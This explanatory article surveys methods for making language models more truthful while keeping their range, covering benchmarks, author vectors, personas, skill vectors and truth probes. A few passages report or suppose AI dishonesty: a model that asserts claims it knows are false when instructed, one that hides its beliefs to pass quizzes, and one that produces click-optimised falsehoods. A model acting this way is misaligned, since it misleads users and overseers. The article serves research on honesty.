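# Truth-oriented fine-tuning of language models without loss of generative range

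## What truth-oriented fine-tuning is and what it must preserve

Truth-oriented fine-tuning is further training that aims to make a language model answer as accurately as its knowledge allows. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns from a large share of what people have written online, including physicists, astrologers, encyclopedists, novelists and many people who were guessing. Afterwards it can write like nearly all of them. An accurate assistant should mostly write like the best informed, but the same model also has to voice a villain's lies, parody a politician, suggest ten names for a café and repair a computer program. Training that improves accuracy can damage these other abilities.

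### Why the likeliest continuation can be false

A base model is a language model that has gone through only this first stage. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to give the actual next token a higher probability. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave it 90 percent and about 4.6 if it gave it 1 percent.

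This formula does not take truth into account. Suppose many texts ask what happens if you break a mirror, and seven in ten reply that you get seven years of bad luck, while three in ten reply that you have to sweep up the glass. A model gets the lowest average penalty by giving the superstition a probability of 70 percent and the reply about the glass 30 percent. Software that always picks the most likely continuation will then print the superstition every time. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the broken mirror as an example of a falsehood that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, would still produce after a prompt had asked for accurate answers.

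A base model continues a text as its probable author would, so the surrounding text shifts the probabilities. It continues a physics textbook with physics and a horoscope with more horoscope. *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals by Owain Evans, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. Imitative falsehoods are errors that the model reproduces because people often write them. Hallucinations, in his narrow sense, come from predicting text badly, as when a model makes up a birth date for an obscure chemist. Common usage has since widened the word to any false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Better prediction gets rid of the made-up date, but it makes the model reproduce imitative falsehoods more reliably. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and found that the larger models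 of the day tended to do worse on it. Many studies of truthfulness have used the test as their measure, though it is now mostly of historical interest.

Evans also asks whether GPT-3 knows that the answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no". Either way, the correct answer is already in the weights, and fine-tuning may only need to make the model give that answer over the others. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed doing this by asking the model to write as a maximally knowledgeable author.

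### The tools

Post-training covers all training after the first stage. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by predicting them token by token, under the same penalty as in the first stage.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person or program marks one answer in each pair as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. When the aim is truth, the better answer is the one with fewer errors.

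In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training on the score alone can push a model into strange or repetitive text, so developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the same model before this training began. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty. The result also depends heavily on what the grader rewards. Evans and colleagues warned that a model trained to collect clicks on headlines could end up producing falsehoods optimised for clicks, perhaps without its developers noticing.

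Other tools work on the model's internal computation. At each word, each of the model's layers computes a hidden state, a list of typically thousands of numbers that later layers use. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from this list. A researcher might train one on the hidden states for a thousand true and a thousand false sentences, then test whether it sorts new sentences correctly. Such a probe often amounts to a direction in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. Steering adds a direction to the hidden state while the model writes, which changes the output without changing the weights.

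### Knowledgeable, truthful, honest

"More accurate" can mean several things, and a method can improve one of them while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. Four ways a model might answer "What is the capital of Australia?" illustrate the differences.

| Answer | What the model internally represents as true | Correct | States a falsehood | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Canberra | yes | no | yes |
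| "Sydney" | Sydney | no | yes | yes |
| "I don't know" | no clear answer | no | no | yes |
| "Sydney" | Canberra | no | yes | no |

Knowledgeableness is how often the model gives the correct answer when it must answer. Truthfulness is how rarely it states something false. Honesty is agreement between what the model states and what it internally represents as true. In the table, the honest mistake and the lie are the same word, so telling them apart requires examining the model's hidden states or its answers in other circumstances. A model can also be truthful but dishonest. Evans imagines a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round in order to do well on science quizzes.

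A model can become more truthful just by abstaining, which means saying "I don't know" or leaving out an uncertain claim. A model that declined every question would never state a falsehood about the world, but it would be useless. Evans therefore wants a truthful system to be candid as well, meaning willing to answer as well as it can. Abstention is still appropriate on hard questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered "unsure" 55.2 percent of the time and wrongly 12.1 percent on a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. It answered the remaining third or so correctly. Its error rate was the lowest of the models compared, but that figure alone would greatly overstate how much the model knew.

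Honesty can also diverge from the other two in a deployed system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model's net score on factual questions was about the same as the previous model's. Under pressure, however, the new model was less honest than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false when it judged that the claims would do little harm.

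Evans and colleagues argued for making truthfulness the standard, with honesty at most an addition to it. Judging truthfulness does not require settling what it means for a machine to believe something. An honesty standard also has a loophole, because strong incentives to say false things could produce a system that sincerely believes them and passes every honesty check. Since nobody can avoid all error, Evans and colleagues aimed to prevent "negligent falsehoods", statements unacceptably likely to be false that the system should have been able to recognise as such. These include the mirror superstition but not mistakes that the best experts share. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022) set rough targets. In ordinary use, 99.9 percent of the model's unhedged claims should be free of negligent falsehood, and nine out of ten AI researchers, given ten messages each, should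 fail to elicit one.

### What the training should leave intact

Both early programmes also included a condition to protect the model's skill at other tasks. Evans asked for techniques that preserve performance on other benchmarks, and Hilton wanted a model that stays competitive with the best of its time across a wide range of language tasks. Neither condition mentions variety of answers, and they cover fiction at most as one task among many. Generative range includes skill at other tasks, but also variety of answers to one prompt and the ability to write fiction and to write as many different authors would.

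A model can lose variety, the ability to write as other authors, or general skills such as arithmetic without losing the other two. A model that tells the same story each of the hundred times it is asked for a bedtime story has lost variety, but it may still write a convincing flat-earther on request and produce working code. It only makes sense to measure variety on prompts with many good answers, which excludes questions such as the capital of Australia. Another model, asked for an astrologer's monologue, breaks off to explain that planets do not influence careers. Training for truth has changed what its characters say as well as what it asserts itself, so it can no longer write as other authors, although its stories may still vary and its translations may be as good as ever. Training on a narrow dataset, such as thousands of short biographies, may make a model worse at arithmetic without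 harming its fiction or variety. A researcher who reports only standard benchmark scores would notice the loss in arithmetic but miss the other two. Detecting those requires counting distinct answers across repeated samples and judging whether imitations fit the requested author.

Some tests of truthfulness conflict with this range. Evans lists "obedient" falsehoods, false statements that a model produces because the user requested them, among the things a benchmark might look for. In his example, the prompt presents "Berlin are the capital of France" as ungrammatical and false and asks for the same meaning in correct grammar, so the right response is a false sentence. Penalizing that response in training would teach the model to refuse copy-editing and many fiction requests, so a grader has to distinguish what the model asserts in its own voice from what it writes to complete a task.

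### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure is a list of short questions with known answers. If a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, the share of correct answers approximates knowledgeableness, and a guess can only help. Permission to abstain matters once errors cost something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, works on that principle. It has 3,000 open-answer questions and allows no tools such as web search, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies, so the model has to answer from its weights. The company publishes three figures for each model:

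- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

A guess with probability *p* of being right adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 to the net score on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out the questions the model got right. A model with 90 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 refusals has a hallucination rate of 80 percent, though it answers only 8 of the 100 questions wrongly.

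Models can reach the same net score with different accuracy and hallucination rates. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on an older set of questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 percent, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. The newer model therefore answered about 23.8 percent of all questions wrongly, and the older one about 22.0 percent. Subtracting those from accuracy gives both a net score of 43. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions, and its additional correct and wrong answers cancelled out. By contrast, LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of only 8 percent, the third lowest on the Artificial Analysis board. It is a very small model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) has observed that accuracy among models with public weights rises strongly with size, so its low rate is much better evidence of caution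 than of knowledge.

A long text such as a biography is seldom entirely right or wrong, so it needs a different procedure. The evaluator splits the text into single claims that can each be understood alone, checks each one against a reference work or search results, and reports the share that are supported. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four claims: her birthplace, her birth year, the two prizes, and the field of both. The last is false, because her second prize was in chemistry, so the sentence scores three out of four. Cutting "both in physics" would raise the score to three out of three but tell the reader less, so a study should report the number of correct claims as well as the share. The score also depends on the reference, because a true claim counts as unsupported if the reference doesn't cover it.

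After the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), the Artificial Analysis board for AA-Omniscience shows the model in first place, with 79 percent of questions answered correctly from memory. Its net score, which penalises wrong answers but not refusals, is 67. Together, these figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12 percent of the questions, or more than half of those it failed to get right. Two models from another laboratory, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, led an earlier version of the board with 65 percent accuracy and a net score of 43. Version 1.1 has since dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison if anything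 understates the gain. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the high scores, because results on the published and secret questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

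## Asking the model to write as a maximally knowledgeable author

In his February 2025 post *Dream, Truth, & Good*, Demski complains that developers train a single model to predict text, state truths and behave well, and mix these aims so carelessly that training for one damages another. When Claude writes fiction, for instance, the assistant's voice tends to get into the story. Demski proposes building the three abilities in stages and giving each of the last two its own author for the model to write as.

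### Pretraining with author vectors

In ordinary training, documents often have no label showing who wrote them or when. In the first stage, Demski would add an author vector, a list of numbers that specifies whose writing the model should predict, and a date vector that specifies when it was written. Developers would supply labels where they have them, and training would infer the rest. The finished model would still have to continue unlabelled text well by inferring the likely author and date.

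Demski models the inference on paragraph vectors, a technique from *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014). A network learns to predict the next word of a paragraph from the vectors of several words in it and from one more vector that belongs to the paragraph as a whole. All paragraphs share the word vectors. The paragraph's vector is its own, so it comes to hold whatever helps prediction and the neighbouring words do not supply, such as the topic. For a new paragraph, the procedure freezes the word vectors and adjusts only the new paragraph's vector until it settles. An unsigned letter could get an author vector in the same way. With the model's weights fixed, one would search for the vector *a* that makes the letter most probable, that is, the one that maximises

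Σ log *p*(wordᵢ | all earlier words, *a*).

Nothing so far makes the vector *a* describe an author rather than a topic or a mood. Demski therefore requires documents by the same person to share one vector, and adds a second network that translates between vectors and written names. When a document's author name is missing, training estimates the name and vector together and penalises different vectors that lead to the same name. One commenter objected that their journal papers, 1990s blog posts and Twitter feed differ in ways an author vector ought to capture. Demski first answered that the date and other labels could account for such differences. He then suggested using two vectors, an abstract one for the person and a more specific one computed from the abstract vector and the date. The model could then predict what someone would have written in a year from which no text by them survives.

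A user of such a model could set the author directly instead of searching for a prompt that evokes one. Averaging the vectors of two essayists should give a writer somewhere between them. Researchers could also look for the main dimensions along which real authors' vectors differ, one of which might be how much the author knows.

### From many authors to a truthful one

In the second stage, developers look for the author vector that represents the most knowledgeable author possible. If there is a "knowledgeable" dimension, they set it to its maximum, and if chemistry, law and other fields have separate dimensions, they maximize all of them. Demski thinks they might in practice have to fine-tune the whole network until it supports such an author.

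This fine-tuning should only add abilities, so the model must still write as well as before under every other author vector. Demski thinks this is possible because the truthful author really exists, as the AI system under construction. Its answers are evidence about one more writer, which gives the model no reason to revise what it has learned about novelists or astrologers. This argument holds for an ideal learner, but in an actual network all authors share the same weights, so an update that improves the model's writing as one author can still worsen its writing as the others.

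Demski also wants the truthful author to learn to imitate the others. Its training questions would include "act like author X" for every author in the system, and a good response would match what the model writes under X's own vector. This keeps the other authors available, and it is also meant to give the truthful author any knowledge the model shows only when writing as someone else. For example, the model might describe knots correctly in a sailor's letters but get them wrong when asked directly. To imitate the sailor, the truthful author would have to draw on the sailor's knowledge.

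Demski would take inspiration for the training procedure from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, but he allows for many other methods. Developers could train several truthful authors, each following a different standard of truth, for users who disagree about the standard. In the third stage, developers train one more author to be helpful, honest and harmless, drawing on the truthful author to reason about what is good. Most users would talk to this author.

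### What writing as an expert can and cannot add

A toy example shows where the gain would come from. Three kinds of writer produce all the text on some subject.

| Writer | Share of the text | Share of answers that are right | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 60% | 40% | 24 points |
| Informed | 30% | 70% | 21 points |
| Expert | 10% | 95% | 9.5 points |

A model that reproduces this mixture is right 54.5 percent of the time. Clues in the prompt shift the mixture. For example, a question might contain a technical term that informed writers use three times as often as casual ones, and experts eight times as often. Multiplying each share of the text by these factors gives weights of 60, 90 and 80, so the expert's share rises from 10 to about 35 percent and accuracy rises to about 71 percent. Setting the author vector to "expert" removes the other two writers, which raises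 accuracy to 95 percent.

The model reaches 95 percent accuracy only on questions where it knows what the expert would say. Suppose it has learned the expert's answers to 60 of 100 questions and gets 57 of those right. On the other 40, it can still write a plausible expert answer, with a precise date or the name of an enzyme. If one in ten of these guesses is right, the model gets 61 answers right and 39 wrong, all in the same assured style. An author who gave the 60 known answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would get 57 right and 3 wrong. Subtracting errors from correct answers gives the model a score of 22 and the author who admits ignorance a score of 54.

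A commenter under Demski's post made the same point with a more extreme case. If you ask a model to predict the words of an all-knowing oracle, and then ask how many fingers you are holding up behind your back, it will name a number, because an oracle would know. The model cannot see your hand, but an oracle would never say "I can't tell." If the model considers every number from zero to five equally likely, it will be wrong five times in six. Unlike the obscure chemist's invented birth date, this error would remain even with better prediction, because even a perfect predictor of oracles would have to name a number.

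A serious problem with turning a "knowledgeable" dimension to its maximum is that the maximum may describe an author who knows more than the network does. The problem is less serious for fine-tuning the network to create a truthful author, because that author is the AI system itself. Its training examples can include a reply that it cannot see a hand it is asked about.

The commenter proposes that the model predict a writer who "knows exactly what I do, no more, no less". Expert-written answers would then be unsuitable as training targets, because the right target depends on what the model knows. If it knows the capital of Australia, the target is "Canberra", and otherwise it is "I don't know". Developers would have to find out what the model knows, for example by asking each question many times and checking whether the answers are consistently correct. If they train the model to state facts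 it lacks, they may teach it to assert things without a basis, and the commenter cited research on fine-tuning with new facts as evidence. If they mark known facts as unknown, the simulated author learns to withhold what it could have said. They would also have to repeat the check during training, since training can change what the model knows. Demski's imitation exercises help ensure that the simulated author knows no less than the model, but developers would also need examples of it saying "I don't know" when the model lacks the answer.

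Describing the limits of an author's knowledge in the prompt does not reliably make a model respect them. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested the reverse case, where the character knows less than the model. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where they hid a mirror, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 models with public weights, characters revealed speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would predict, and speech they could not hear 72 points more often. Yet when Zhang asked the models directly what the character could understand, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87 percent of scenes.

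Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely made this mistake, so a capable model can keep to the limits of what a character knows. But some models' success depended on minor formatting details. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description. The reliable fix was to give the model only what the character could observe. No similar fix exists when the model writes as a truthful author, because removing text from the prompt can't supply knowledge missing from the model's weights.

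### Training with source labels

Testing whether a model can learn to write differently for different labels does not require Demski's full design. *CTRL* (2019) introduced a language model that always receives a control code before the text. An ordinary model learns *p*(*x*), the probability of a text *x*, whereas CTRL learns *p*(*x* | *c*), its probability given the code *c*, so changing the code changes what the model writes from the first word on.

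In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to modern training data. They put the name of the source website at the start of each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 percent after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The unlabelled final phase was essential, since a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 percent when tested without labels. Demski's plan may face the same problem, because his model must also handle unlabelled text.

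The labels also gave crude control over how knowledgeable an author the model imitated. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the labelled model scored 54.7 percent with no source in the prompt, 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The weights were the same each time, so the 7.3-point gap comes from the address in the prompt. The gain was much smaller when the prompt also contained five worked examples, perhaps because the examples already indicate what kind of text should follow. With those examples, adding an address invented to suit each test, such as a fictitious quiz site, raised the average across ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2 percent.

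Gao and colleagues also replaced the website names with random strings and found the same benefit to training. Knowing which documents belong together therefore speeds up learning, whatever the label means. The label's meaning does matter when someone asks for a source that never existed. A model can infer something about an invented quiz site from the familiar words in its address, but an unused random string would give it no information. Demski's maximally knowledgeable author also wrote none of the training text, so the vectors would need an order that extends beyond the authors the model has seen.

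Labeling documents by quality has helped less than labeling them by web address. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with scores for educational quality and with labels for topic and format. Models trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary models trained on 100 billion. Neither the quality scores, which come closest to a "knowledgeable" label, nor the topic and format labels noticeably changed the speed of learning. Gao and colleagues did find topics as useful as addresses, but their topics were specific phrases that another model had written for each document, such as "technology leader biography".

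*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports another drawback in experiments with artificial languages generated by formal grammars. Labels during training improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, probably because a long prompt contains enough clues to infer the missing label. Many questions to an assistant are a single line, so a truthful author's vector would have to be set explicitly rather than left for the model to infer.

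### Authors that ordinary models already represent

Models trained without labels also learn a good deal about who is writing. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut novels into short excerpts, ran them through a one-billion-parameter Llama model and recorded the hidden state at the last token. A probe on these states distinguished George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Another classifier identified which of several novels an excerpt came from with 75 percent accuracy, and its errors were mostly between books by the same author. About 16 directions in hidden-state space carried nearly all the usable information.

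Sixteen directions would make a compact author vector, but it is less clear what they describe. The probes still worked after Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the words of each excerpt, so much of the signal comes from vocabulary, including characters' names and subject matter. An author's style is also distinct from the accuracy of their writing. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, an untested proposal, would isolate the author more carefully by keeping only the hidden-state features that stay constant across one person's texts on different topics. A researcher could then fix these features, have the model write as that person and ask them questions.

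*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes an experiment that comes close to adding a new author using only vectors. The experimenter froze Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter base model, and trained only a set of vectors added to its hidden states, so that the model would predict conversations between users and an assistant. This applies the paragraph-vector procedure to a modern network. With 92,000 to 276,000 trained numbers, the model answered as an AI assistant and scored close to the fully post-trained version on a simple evaluation of 25 tasks, though it often failed to end its turn.

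Because the weights stay fixed, removing the vectors restores the original model with all its other authors, as Demski's design requires. The experiment did not test whether the new author was more accurate than the old ones. One set of vectors in the experiment worked better at one and a half times its trained strength, but it tended to produce Spanish at three times and made the model stop writing immediately beyond about four times.

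### Turning up skill in a chess model

The clearest demonstration of a "knowledgeable" dimension comes from chess, where players have ratings and games have winners. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Adam Karvonen studied small language models trained only to predict the next character in records of real online games. To predict the moves of both strong and weak players, a model has to estimate how good the players are. A probe on the hidden states distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy.

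The larger model, with 50 million parameters, won about 70 percent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. When Karvonen started the games from boards scrambled by 20 random moves, it won only 17 percent. It might have memorised familiar positions, or it might have been correctly predicting weak play, because people whose games begin with 20 random moves are probably bad at chess. The probe supported the second explanation, classifying 99.4 percent of the players in the scrambled games as weak.

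Karvonen then built a skill vector. He averaged the model's hidden states over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Adding the resulting 512 numbers to the hidden state should make the model predict the moves of a stronger player, and subtracting them should make it predict those of a weaker one. The win rates come from 30,000 games.

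| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, scrambled | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, scrambled | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

When games started from scrambled boards, the vector multiplied the larger model's win rate by 2.6. The model could already play better, but it played weakly because it was predicting weak players. When games started from the normal position, the model already played about as well as it could without the vector, which added less than three points. This agrees with the toy example, in which choosing a better author helps to the extent that the model was imitating a worse one and is able to imitate the better one. When Karvonen scaled the vector up too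 far, the model produced random characters instead of legal moves.

Chess is a favourable case because skill lies largely along one scale, with thousands of rated games at both ends. Knowledge of the world, by contrast, is divided into fields, and a writer who is excellent on tax law may know very little about birds. A chess player must also move in every position, so these experiments offer no evidence on whether a stronger author would abstain when it should.

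### The truthful persona

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that a model that learns to predict sources that tend to be right could group them into a truthful persona. Such sources, which include encyclopedias and public health agencies, resemble each other in tone and in the facts they accept, though none is right about everything. The model could then infer from a prompt whether this persona is speaking and choose its answer accordingly.

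They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. If the model settles on a persona while it reads the question, its hidden state should indicate whether the answer will be truthful before it starts answering. A probe on the question alone predicted this with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65 percent, which is above chance but far from reliable.

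The fine-tuning results are stronger. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent by an automatic judge and from 32 to 58 percent by human judgement. Training on false answers lowered the automatic figure to 10 percent. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia or search questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the effect. Training on a quarter of the examples worked as well as training on all of them. Learning that blood type does not determine personality cannot teach a model about the climate, so the training must have changed which of its available answers the model gives.

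The model might have generalised in a shallow way. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. "No" is therefore often the right reply, and a model could gain a lot just by disagreeing more often. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, within the margin of error of about 10 points, while untruthful training lowered it to 31 percent. There is therefore better evidence that a model can generalise falsehood to a new test than that it can generalise truth.

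Joshi and colleagues tested whether the persona depends on the training text by training small networks from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each arithmetic symbol had a true and a false meaning, such as addition when used correctly and subtraction when used incorrectly. In one version of the data, some authors were reliable on nearly all symbols and others on hardly any. In the other, each author was reliable on a different few. Only networks trained on the first version consistently extended an author's reliability, or unreliability, to a symbol they had never seen that author use.

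Probes on the networks from the first version could recover both the true and the false result just before the network wrote its answer, whichever author it was writing as. The network had apparently computed both and then selected one, which would explain why a small amount of fine-tuning has a large effect. However, the invented authors had explicit labels and both meanings were equally easy to learn, neither of which is true of text from the web.

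### Asking for an expert in the prompt

A simple version of Demski's idea is to start a prompt with "You are an expert in biology". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of 162 different roles on models from four families, using 2,410 factual questions. The models did no better with a role than without one.

Later studies found effects in both directions, most of them small. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B, which improved significantly on 37 percent of tasks and got worse on none when given the role of an expert in the individual question's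 field. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, often lowered accuracy, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case, and larger models were no more robust. Describing an author in words seems to introduce unintended associations.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with a very short expert description and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one case, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, then got it wrong when prompted to act as a mathematician. The same kind of prompt improved scores for writing, role-play and extracting information. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following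 mode, which helps with style and format but interferes with recalling facts. As in the toy example, the model imitates an expert's style without gaining the expert's knowledge.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, gave expert prompts to four Qwen3 models on a corrected version of MMLU. Accuracy changed by −0.2 points for the model with 4 billion parameters, +0.3 for 8 billion, +1.2 for 14 billion and +1.8 for 32 billion. For subjects in which the prompt had hurt the smallest model, they also tried a longer description of the expert. This eliminated a 7-point loss in college physics and reduced a 9-point loss in anatomy to 4. Only two of the seven subjects they list ended above the score without a persona, by 1 and 2 points. Some recovery was likely anyway, because they had picked subjects with poor results, and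 a longer description of an expert does not give the model the expert's knowledge.

These gains are far smaller than the 26 points that the larger chess model gained from the skill vector on scrambled boards. Most of the models in the persona studies had already had post-training, which rewards good answers, so they were probably writing as a fairly well-informed author before they were asked to write as an expert. The chess model gained most where its context implied a weak player, and an exam question gives a language model little reason to imitate someone ignorant. An exam that does not penalise guessing also cannot reveal the problem with the fingers.

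## Whether the model contains a direction for truth or knowledge

Karvonen could make a chess model play better because its hidden states varied with the players' strength along a direction he could find. In a language model, a similar direction could represent at least three properties: whether a statement is true, how much its writer knows, and whether the model has learned the answer. Discussions of "truth directions" often treat these as one property, but they can differ. A poorly informed travel blogger may correctly write that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which the model has learned. A well-informed historian may correctly date a treaty that the model has never encountered.

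Researchers have tested whether models represent the truth of a statement far more thoroughly than whether they represent the writer's knowledge or their own. The chess model is still the clearest evidence that a model can represent the writer's knowledge. Joshi and colleagues provide further support, since they had modest success in predicting truthful answers from the question alone. A few studies have looked for the model's own knowledge, mostly with short factual questions.

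### Finding a direction

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. A true statement adds 1 to the first number and a false one subtracts 1 from it. Formal wording adds 2 to both numbers, and casual wording subtracts 2 from both. Four statements then have these hidden states:

| Statement | Hidden state | First number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
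| True, casual | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, formal | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, casual | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The simplest method is the difference of means, which Karvonen used for chess skill. The true statements here average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Logistic regression instead gives a statement with hidden state *h* the probability σ(*w*·*h*) of being true, where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and adjusts the weights *w* to make the correct labels probable. On these four points it converges to the direction (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between true and false.

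Logistic regression gives the better classifier. It subtracts the second number from the first, and the result is positive for both true statements and negative for both false ones. The difference of means uses only the first number, which misclassifies two of the four statements. But the difference of means better describes how the hidden state changes with truth. Adding it, (2, 0), to the state of the false formal statement gives (3, 2), the state of the true formal one. Adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), instead gives (2, 1), which is on the true side but only half as formal.

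Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, pointed out this weakness of logistic regression and recommended the difference of means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. To classify new statements of the same kind, they multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the hidden states vary within each class. They then estimate the probability that a statement is true as σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹*h*). In the example, this correction tilts (2, 0) back towards (1, −1), so the same calculation gives both a direction and a good classifier.

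Many studies score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe separates the two groups but ranks them in reverse. Because a probe uses thousands of activation values, it can easily pick up some quirk of its training sentences, so the informative tests use sentences of a different kind.

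### Early probes and the word "not"

The first influential method used no truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the hidden state for each and subtracted the average "yes" state from the first and the average "no" state from the second, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimise

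[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, minimizes a loss with two terms. The first penalizes probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to one. The second penalizes answering one half every time. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own outputs and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels.

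Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of their models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. UnifiedQA had started to imitate the wrong answers in the prompt, but its hidden states still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Truth-oriented fine-tuning is meant to exploit this situation.

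However, properties other than truth also satisfy the formula. A consistent astrologer's answers would, for example, because an astrologer who says yes to a question says no to its opposite. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that once the method has removed the difference between "yes" and "no", it finds the most prominent remaining difference, which is not guaranteed to be knowledge.

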